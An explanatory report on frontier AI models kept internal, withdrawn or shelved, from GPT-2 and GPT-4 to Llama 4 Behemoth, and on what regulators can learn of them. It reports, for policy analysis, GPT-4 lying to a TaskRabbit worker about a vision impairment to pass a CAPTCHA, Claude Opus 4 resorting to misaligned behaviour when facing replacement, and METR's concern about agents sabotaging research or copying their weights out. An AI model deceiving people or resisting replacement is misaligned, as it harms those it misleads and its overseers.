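# Frontier AI models that are kept secret, withdrawn or shelved, and how regulators learn of them

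## What it means for an AI model to be secret, withdrawn or shelved

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train these models, and most people use them through a chatbot or a programming assistant. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output is useful. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The company that trained the model, called the developer, often keeps the weights to itself and sells access over the internet, but some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

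Many models are not available to the public. Developers keep some for their own staff, offer some to a few partners, take some offline after release and abandon others during or after training. The public may still know about a model it cannot use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 without making it generally available, while companies have used other models internally for months before anyone outside heard of them. In the strict sense, a model is secret only if outsiders don't know about it, so a withdrawn or shelved model can be well known.

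### From first experiment to general release

Researchers begin work on a new model by training small experimental models to find out which methods deserve a large budget. In a podcast interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called such tests essential before a long and costly run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models took 9.6% of it. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that the companies never released. The sample is small and the error margins are wide, but in all three companies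 most of the spending went on work that led to no public product and that outsiders normally hear nothing about.

Next comes the main training run, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text, mostly by predicting what follows. A run at the frontier usually lasts two to four months and uses many thousands of specialized chips. If the developer rents its machines, the owner of the data center knows that a very large job is under way. Others can sometimes infer it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that the run that produced OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The range is broad even though OpenAI had already released and named the model. For an unannounced model, the same images would show little more than that the data center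 was busy.

After learning from text, the model usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and receives a reward for good results. This is one of a group of techniques called post-training, which are increasingly the source of improvements in capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of them need very little computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, found that one such technique, applied to a model with 405 billion parameters, took roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation of the original training. Post-training can therefore make a publicly known model stronger without any sign that a data center's neighbors, or its owner, would notice.

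Outsiders tend to first become involved during internal testing, when the developer's staff measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities. The developer may invite a government institute or a private evaluator to help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their safeguards. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, surveyed developers, some answered that outside safety tests came before broad internal use of a model, and others that they came after, which means that outside testers at some companies may get access to a model later than most of the staff.

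Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues prefer a wider definition that includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining its infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition is useful because a model on public sale may have permissions inside the company that no customer could get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal systems that can read a company's private code, write to it and start new training runs. Staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests.

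A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement. During this time, outsiders depend on what the company decides to tell them or on accidental disclosures. Information about Mythos Preview became public early because Anthropic had misconfigured its web content management system, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

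In a restricted release, the developer gives access to chosen customers, researchers or public agencies. Those partners know that the model exists, but the public may not. Denain and Wu excluded from their estimates any models that the companies served directly to customers without a public release. In a general release, users, academics, journalists and competitors can all try the model and share their findings. The developer often also publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and risks. Outsiders can still directly observe only the version on sale, not any variants that staff use.

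### Five ways a model can end up

The documented cases fall under five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the developer does | Who can still run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for internal use | Uses the model in its own work and offers it to nobody else | The developer |
| Given to partners only | Allows access to selected outsiders | The developer and, while access lasts, its partners |
| Withdrawn | Takes offline a model that users already had | The developer, and anyone who has a copy of the weights |
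| Halted in training | Stops a training run before the model is finished | The developer, from the last saved copy of the weights |
| Shelved | Drops a release that it had planned or announced | The developer, if it kept the weights |

A model can fall into more than one of these categories. Staff may keep using a model after the company shelves its release. A halted training run can restart from its last saved copy, so outsiders can't tell a paused run from an abandoned one until the company says which it is. Some models were never candidates for release. Developers train them to study a method or find its limits, and the public may learn of such a model only through a result it produced.

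All five outcomes leave the model's weights in place. Even after cutting off access, a developer can store the weights, run them for its own staff, use them to train other models, or delete them. Storing a model is cheap compared with serving it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number, and promises to preserve the weights of every released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists that model as retired on January 5, 2026. It was the first to go through the company's full retirement process. The promise does not cover a model that Anthropic trained and then set aside unused, which the company may keep or delete.

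Training other models is the least visible of these uses. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. A model that never goes on sale can therefore shape one that millions of people use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that adds up the computation behind a distilled model need not include the computation it used to train the stronger model. Deleting a model would rule out further use, but an outsider has no ready way to confirm that a company has deleted every copy.

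### Why an unreleased model can matter to a regulator

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the nonprofit evaluation group METR, argues that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, and can do so before anyone sells it. Product safety rules therefore fit AI badly, because they usually centre on a test before sale. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards because the main danger is to the person who buys the product.

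Theft is the clearest example. A criminal group or foreign government that copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions, whether or not the model was ever on sale. METR adds that this risk outlasts the others. When a company stops using a model, its staff can no longer misuse it, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the company stores them, so a withdrawn model still needs guarding.

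Employees pose a separate risk. A helpful-only model refuses nothing asked of it by anyone with access, and Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who could rewrite a model's standing instructions might direct it to serve their own interests. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent such misuse.

The model may also do harm that nobody asked for. METR is concerned that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, might pursue goals their developers did not intend, sabotage research or copy their weights to outside computers. This could happen during training or testing. Some evidence of the underlying behavior comes from Anthropic, which reported that Claude Opus 4, in fictional scenarios where it faced replacement, strongly preferred to argue its case by ethical means, but turned to "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the testers left it no other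 option. Such scenarios are weak evidence of how often a model would act this way in ordinary work, but they show why testing needs precautions, particularly if the model can reach real systems.

The remaining worry is that an internal model could speed up research inside one company. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that the same performance takes a third of the training computation a year later. They then suppose that an internal model raises the yearly factor from three to nine. Since nine is three squared, the company would make a normal year's improvement in six months. They describe this as tripling the rate, although the same improvement would take half as long, not a third. Each better model could then speed up work on the next. Because the gains come from software, the company would not need new buildings or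 more chips, which are the things outsiders watch.

The arithmetic is sound, but the factor of nine is an assumption. Anthropic has since disclosed that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, a figure that Charnock and colleagues cite. That is a large effect on individual work, but it does not translate directly into faster progress, which also depends on computing power and how long experiments take. Stix and colleagues go further and describe company leaders using a secret model to gain political power. They present these cases as hypothetical and acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal use.

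They also expect developers to increasingly hold back their best models, since a model that automates research could be worth more inside the company than on the market. Recent practice looks more like delayed release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis with later updates, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that appear to have been used internally before release. Such a list can only include models that became known.

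### The case against disclosure, and where to draw a line

Developers have legitimate reasons to say little about their models. Announcing that a large training run has begun reveals something about a company's strategy to competitors long before there is a product, and details of how staff use a model may give away methods that took years to develop. Charnock and colleagues, who favor disclosure, accept both points. They add that news of a large shift of computing power toward internal research could push rivals to do the same, so disclosure meant to reduce risk would speed up the race. Security is another reason. A full description of a company's safeguards would help an attacker get around them, and METR concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from theft.

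Most experiments fail. If a company reported every abandoned training run, it would overwhelm the regulator with reports about models that were never any good. A company may also shelve a model for ordinary reasons, such as it being too expensive to run or no better than the one before it.

Much of the disagreement shrinks if companies can disclose information without publishing it. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators, or to trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. Some facts would become public after a delay. Maheshwari and colleagues would likewise send most information about insider threats to regulators in confidence. Confidential disclosure answers the objection about competitors fairly well. As Charnock and colleagues admit, it does not help a company that fears what the regulator might think. It also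 leaves the regulator reliant on the company's own account. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because officials need information to oversee internal models and only oversight could compel companies to provide it.

When a duty to report begins also matters. Maheshwari and colleagues would require a risk report whenever a developer puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use. Developers would then not have to report failed experiments, but they also would not have to report a powerful model that sits unused in storage, where it could still be stolen. Some laws therefore tie the duty to training instead.

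A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a legal duty applies. For most language models, the count is approximately 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Active parameters are the weights in use at each step, and tokens are the words or word fragments in the training text.

The factor of six combines about two operations per active parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. Erben and colleagues favor this kind of measure partly because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so it is available even for a model that never goes on sale. They would count only the final training run and leave out abandoned experimental branches. The weakness they identify is that the measure can miss gains from post-training. A developer that keeps improving an old model with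 methods that use little compute can end up with a far more capable one while the count hardly rises.

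## GPT-2 and GPT-4: models held back before disclosure laws existed

No law required OpenAI to tell anyone about GPT-2 in 2019 or about GPT-4 in 2022 and early 2023. The first US federal duty to report on large models came later in 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and then kept the largest version from the public for almost nine months. It said nothing publicly about GPT-4 for about seven months, while outside experts tested the model and Microsoft tried it on search users in India.

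### GPT-2: announced and withheld

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could then continue almost any passage a user gave it. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (February 14, 2019), OpenAI estimated that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and admitted that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

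OpenAI said it held GPT-2 back because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive posts or spam. It withheld the weights, the training data and the training code, and released only a much smaller version with a technical paper. In the announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. Later accounts, such as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, make the announcement sound more certain by saying that OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release".

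The company also expected others to reproduce its work. It hoped that withholding the model would limit who could do so at first and give researchers time to discuss when to publish such systems. In the same post, it urged governments to start measuring progress in AI capabilities more systematically.

OpenAI at first promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. In May 2019, according to MIT Technology Review, it instead adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time.

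| Date in 2019 | Version open to everyone | Access to larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | None announced |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners in AI and security |
| August 20 | 774 million | Four research institutions study the full model |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | No larger version remained |

OpenAI originally listed the three smaller GPT-2 models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, which is why accounts of their sizes differ. It justified the May release partly by saying that many others could already train a model of that size.

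Between the release stages, outside researchers studied the versions the public could not use. In August OpenAI named Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin as partners. The Cornell researchers found that 72% of readers in one group considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

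By the final release in November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. But it also reported that the Middlebury researchers had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, while in August the company had said that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. The best argument for release was that people found the full model only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public. They rated the two models 6.91 and 6.72 on a ten-point scale.

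The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because the public did not have the full model while OpenAI was looking for misuse. It is better evidence about the smaller versions, though OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

Many researchers suspected another motive from the start. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who study language software had reacted mostly negatively. Some complained that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to attract media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported withholding the model, arguing that AI research could be sustainable only if developers considered a model's likely misuse before releasing it. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia and quoted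 in The Decoder, thought the staged release was of little use because the work was so easy to replicate, but saw some value in the precedent.

OpenAI's motive remains a matter of opinion, and caution and publicity may both have played a part. There is more evidence about whether the delay had any effect. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Yet for at least six months nobody publicly released a version as large as OpenAI's, partly because other developers cooperated. Teams at the software company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence adopted similar staged releases.

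The restriction also held because nobody leaked the weights. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Most developers came to prefer releasing models with safeguards, and withholding a model on safety grounds became prominent again only in 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview.

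### GPT-4: in use and unannounced

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI had been working on its deployment since early that month but kept the trained model unannounced for about seven months, until its launch on March 14, 2023. Before the launch, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions, partly because it feared that releasing GPT-4 would push competitors into a race and lower safety standards. Forecasters it recruited to estimate this effect predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model less would each reduce it, but OpenAI launched in March without the extra delay.

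Outside testers had access for much of this time. OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50 experts in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. It acknowledged that these experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its choices probably favored the concerns of academics and AI companies.

GPT-4 was in some respects more dangerous before its release than after. The testers worked with early versions that had few safeguards. One of these versions gave steps for making a dangerous chemical at home. The released version refused the same request. On questions about weapons, testers found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, although many of its answers were too vague or inaccurate to use.

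The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Its researchers connected the model to a program that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

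The center concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. Its researchers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and OpenAI did not give them the final version released to customers, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI conceded in the system card that a reliable judgment about the released model would require tests with both fine-tuning and the final version.

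When OpenAI did publish a technical report on GPT-4, it left out how it had built the model. The report gives exam results, including a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but not the model's size, design, hardware, training data, training method or total computation. OpenAI cited competition and safety, and promised to share further technical details with additional outside parties who could advise it on how much to publish. One chart plots training computation, but on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1. Readers can see that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models that used a thousandth of the computation or less, but not the actual amounts. Outsiders could not calculate the total with the usual formula either, because it requires the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

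### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied the computing infrastructure for GPT-4's training. In November 2022 it was apparently testing a chatbot for its Bing search engine in India and Indonesia, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. The test became widely known only in February 2023, after the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India seemed to have encountered it months earlier. Semafor criticized Microsoft for not initially disclosing the test or what it had learned from it. That February, Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group, running it on a version of GPT-4 weeks before OpenAI announced the model.

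In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. In a 2023 document for the British government, Microsoft described this as "well ahead of regulation" and listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through this review.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw had told the New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they did.

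That admission makes it fairly certain that the Indian test began before the board had reviewed GPT-4. The New Yorker's reporting is the only source for the claim that OpenAI advised against the test. Microsoft's statement to the British government could still be accurate, since the board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the test and before the wider launch. Even so, a review that one partner could skip gave little protection to the people in the test, who did not know they were using an unreleased model.

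### What OpenAI's board knew

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and was responsible for overseeing its managers. According to Madhyamam, one director, Tasha McCauley, learned of the Indian test informally, after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft kept the test from OpenAI's leadership at the time. If so, Altman may not have known of it when the board met. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023.

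Another director, Helen Toner, described a similar gap around ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). She accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and in some cases lying to it. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, replied that OpenAI was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and referred to an independent review of Altman's firing (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

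Toner repeated the account in a video deposition that jurors saw in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal. Elizabeth Lopatto, a reporter who followed the trial, noted that Toner had found out from screenshots and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Altman also testified, and when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

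Toner left the board after the failed attempt to remove Altman and is hardly a neutral witness, but Toner's account stayed the same over two years, and neither Taylor's reply nor Altman's answer contradicts it on the launch. OpenAI presented ChatGPT quietly, and its staff may simply not have thought the launch was something to bring to the board. Still, the account shows that a government could not have relied on the board to pass on news of a launch. It does not show that the directors were unaware of GPT-4, because ChatGPT ran on an older model, GPT-3.5.

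### What officials could have asked about

The public waited about as long for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, but officials knew only about GPT-2 during the wait. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, testified before Congress in June 2019, according to The Decoder, when the company had yet to release the two largest versions of GPT-2. Members could ask about versions they could not yet use. From August 2022 to March 2023, they had no confirmation that GPT-4 existed unless someone at OpenAI, at Microsoft or among the testers told them.

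OpenAI also withheld different things about the two models. In 2019 it published GPT-2's size and the source of its training text, but until November only OpenAI and its chosen partners could run the full model. In 2023 it let any customer run GPT-4 but did not disclose the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it, so an official who used the model still could not have checked whether it crossed a compute threshold.

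## Arrakis, Claude 3.5 Opus and Llama 4 Behemoth: models dropped without a full account

Outsiders never got to test OpenAI's Arrakis, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus or Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, unlike GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI held back at first but eventually released. The developers said little about why they dropped the models, and most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from unnamed sources. Meta did publish enough about Behemoth's training for an outsider to estimate how much computation it used.

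### Arrakis

OpenAI began work on Arrakis in late 2022, according to people who spoke to The Information, the technology news site that broke the story in October 2023. OpenAI had already finished GPT-4 and wanted a model that could run ChatGPT more cheaply. It also hoped to show Microsoft how fast it could produce new models, because the two companies were finishing talks on a $10 billion investment.

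The savings were supposed to come from a sparse design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of input. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* relays reporting that training started in the spring of 2023, that the team soon saw the model was not performing well enough, and that OpenAI's leadership cancelled it after a month of attempted fixes. The sparse design had worked in early tests, and it is unclear why it failed in the larger model.

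The Information wrote that Arrakis ran less efficiently than OpenAI had expected, while The Decoder also mentioned problems with quality. Both accounts may be right, since a cheaper model saves money only if its answers are good enough to replace those of the expensive one.

All of this comes from unnamed people. OpenAI had not announced Arrakis, and it did not immediately reply to a request for comment that Business Insider sent outside working hours for *OpenAI tried to develop an AI model named after a dystopian hellscape* (2023). Some Microsoft executives knew enough about the project to be disappointed by its failure, according to Meyer's *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* (2023). The Decoder separately reported an anonymous leaker's earlier, bolder claims, including that Arrakis could generate video and act as an autonomous agent. These claims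 deserve much less weight than The Information's account. OpenAI may have reused some of the work in later models, but nobody has said what happened to the weights.

### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic did announce its missing model, Claude 3.5 Opus. It sold Claude in three sizes, with Opus the largest and Sonnet in the middle. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024, it promised in the same post that Claude 3.5 Opus would follow "later this year". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the post at the time.

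By November, Anthropic had removed the mention of Opus from its website. Willison also quoted Bloomberg's report that a spokesperson called this a marketing decision to show only models that were available and benchmarked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company still planned to release the model, but he would not commit to a date. Anthropic never released it, and PromptLayer's *Everything we know* (2024), a software company's page with later updates, still listed it as unreleased in July 2026.

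In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis offered an explanation in *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024). According to the article, Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and the model performed well. To improve a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic then used Opus to generate synthetic data (artificial examples for Sonnet to learn from) and to help with reward modeling, which scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Sonnet improved a great deal while costing about the same to run, so selling the more expensive Opus no longer made economic sense. Patel and colleagues stated this as fact without saying how they knew.

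A month later, Amodei appeared to contradict them in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he denied that a bigger or costlier model had been involved "in any way" in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder, in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, interpreted this as ruling out the use of synthetic data from Opus.

Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October. Patel and colleagues were writing about the October version. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, which means between January and April 2024, and those dates fit the June version. His statement may still have covered both, and "in any way" is strong, but it does not clearly settle the matter for the October version.

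Amodei's denial also leaves open whether Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Opus at all. In the same essay, he mentions that AI companies sometimes use spare chips to train larger models that "are not yet ready" or that need more than one attempt. That could describe Opus, but he does not name it. The evidence best supports the conclusion that Anthropic planned the model and, as of November 2024, still intended to release it. The claim that Anthropic finished the model and used it internally rests on one firm's report, part of which Amodei seems to have denied.

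### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta previewed Behemoth on April 5, 2025, the day it released two smaller models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Like Arrakis, Behemoth was a sparse model. It had nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active at each step, according to Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Meta claimed it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "the highest performing base model in the world", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now*. Meta said Behemoth was still training, and gave no release date.

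Nobody outside the company could check those scores, and there was soon reason to doubt them. Scout and Maverick did poorly on independent tests. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Williams (2026) explains in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that Meta had tuned particular versions to do well on prominent benchmarks and then released different ones. Meta published Behemoth's scores in the same announcement as those for Scout and Maverick, but LeCun's admission does not prove that Behemoth's were inflated too.

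The delays became public on May 15, when the Wall Street Journal reported them, citing unnamed sources, in an article summarized in PYMNTS's *Meta Delays Rollout of Behemoth AI Model Amid Performance Concerns*. Meta had planned internally to release Behemoth in April, then in June, and now did not expect to launch it before the fall. It had never publicly committed to a date, so it had no official delay to explain. Its engineers were struggling to improve the model, and people at the company worried that it would not live up to Meta's public statements. Some engineers also doubted that it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release, according to the news site Mezha.

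In June, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence lab. In July, according to Slashdot's summary, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had held it back because of poor internal results. The teams working on the model had stopped testing it once Meta announced the new lab. Two people with knowledge of the matter said that Wang and other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and building a closed model, whose weights Meta would not release. They had made no final decision.

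A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch, whose story appears in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, that the company would keep releasing leading open-source models, and added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically". The statement was consistent with dropping Behemoth but did not confirm it. In August the New York Times reported that Wang's team had abandoned the model and started a new one from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025).

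No later status has been reported for Behemoth, which had still not appeared when Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Wang described Muse Spark as built from scratch, but some insiders said that it relied on Llama 4 code and datasets, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*. It is not publicly known whether Meta kept Behemoth's weights.

### How Behemoth shaped a released model

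Before dropping Behemoth, Meta used the model's outputs to train Maverick, a public model, through a method called distillation.

In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token in a text and then adjusts its weights according to the token that actually follows. Given "The capital of Australia is", the correct answer is "Canberra" and every other word is wrong. Engineers call this a hard target. A teacher model provides a soft target, a probability for every possible next token. It might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 7% and "banana" almost nothing. From these probabilities, the student model also learns which wrong answers are nearly right, information that the original text does not contain.

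Training usually combines the two. In a simple version, the quantity that the student tries to minimize is:

total error = w × error against the hard target + (1 − w) × error against the soft target

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student learns from the text versus the teacher. Meta said it changed this balance during training but did not publish its formula.

Producing soft targets takes a lot of computation because the teacher has to process all the text that the student will learn from. Meta reduced this computation with a method it called codistillation. It used the outputs Behemoth produced during its own training as targets for most of Maverick's training data, and ran Behemoth separately only on text added later. Meta said the method substantially improved Maverick's quality.

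Anyone who downloads Maverick gets a model that Behemoth helped to train, even though Behemoth itself was cancelled. Maverick has about a fifth of Behemoth's total parameters and contains none of its weights, so a user could not reconstruct Behemoth from Maverick, and a regulator that tested Maverick would learn little about the upper limit of Behemoth's abilities.

Meta itself announced the relationship in Behemoth's case. SemiAnalysis described a similar one between Claude 3.5 Opus and Sonnet, but Anthropic appears to have denied it.

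### Estimating the computation behind Behemoth

Meta's figures also make it possible to check Behemoth against legal compute thresholds. With 288 billion active parameters and a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives:

6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about five times the EU threshold of 10^25, above which developers have extra duties. It is about half the 10^26 threshold in US state laws, the first of which did not take effect until January 2026.

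The number of tokens is the least certain part. In a passage about training Behemoth, Meta said its "overall data mixture" was 30 trillion tokens, but it did not say that Behemoth had processed exactly that many. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey with almost the same title as Meta's post, warns against confusing this figure with the counts for the released models, which were about 22 trillion for Maverick and 40 trillion for Scout. Using those counts for Behemoth shows how much the uncertainty matters.

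| Assumed training text | Estimated computation for Behemoth |
|---|---|
| 22 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 operations |
| 30 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10^25 operations |
| 40 trillion tokens | 6.9 × 10^25 operations |

All three results fall between the two thresholds. Behemoth would have reached the EU threshold with about 5.8 trillion training tokens and the US threshold with about 58 trillion. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which Meta said it had carried out on a large scale, but the extra compute would have had to nearly double the total to reach the US threshold of 10^26.

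Meta's hardware figures provide a second check. Meta trained Behemoth on about 32,000 chips, each performing 390 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 5.2 × 10^25 operations would take about 48 days without interruptions, which is plausible for a run of this size. That is roughly 37 million chip-hours, five times the 7.4 million that Meta reported for Scout and Maverick together. By this estimate, Behemoth, which Meta never released, used most of the computing time spent on the final Llama 4 models.

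The same formula gives about 4.1 × 10^24 operations for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick, both below the EU threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Behemoth's 5.2 × 10^25 would not count toward Maverick's total. It is less clear whether the compute used to produce the soft targets would count. Running Behemoth once over 22 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough on its own to put Maverick over the threshold. But Meta obtained most of the soft targets while training Behemoth, so it could argue that the compute belongs to Behemoth's total.

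No outsider could make such an estimate for Arrakis or Claude 3.5 Opus, because neither developer published its model's number of parameters or amount of training text.

### Danger, or ordinary failure?

According to the reporting, Arrakis was dropped for poor efficiency, Claude 3.5 Opus for cost and Llama 4 Behemoth for weak results. None of the reporting gives danger as the reason, though people may suspect it when a company drops a powerful model without explaining why. The reported reasons are believable, partly because two of them are embarrassing. A company hiding a dangerous discovery would be unlikely to leak that its flagship model was a disappointment, especially after its chief executive had praised it in public.

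Disappointing results are also common. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a report that OpenAI's Orion improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion anyway, as GPT-4.5. Other models are superseded before release. Anthropic's next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, after which the company had little reason to launch Claude 3.5 Opus.

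Meta publicly cited a safety concern when it restricted access to a later model, Muse Spark. Wang told Bloomberg that early training had "triggered some high-risk areas", particularly in biology, and gave this as a reason for not publishing the weights. Meta still offered the model through its own apps. This is a single case from a year later, under new leadership, so it cannot show what Meta would have done with Behemoth.

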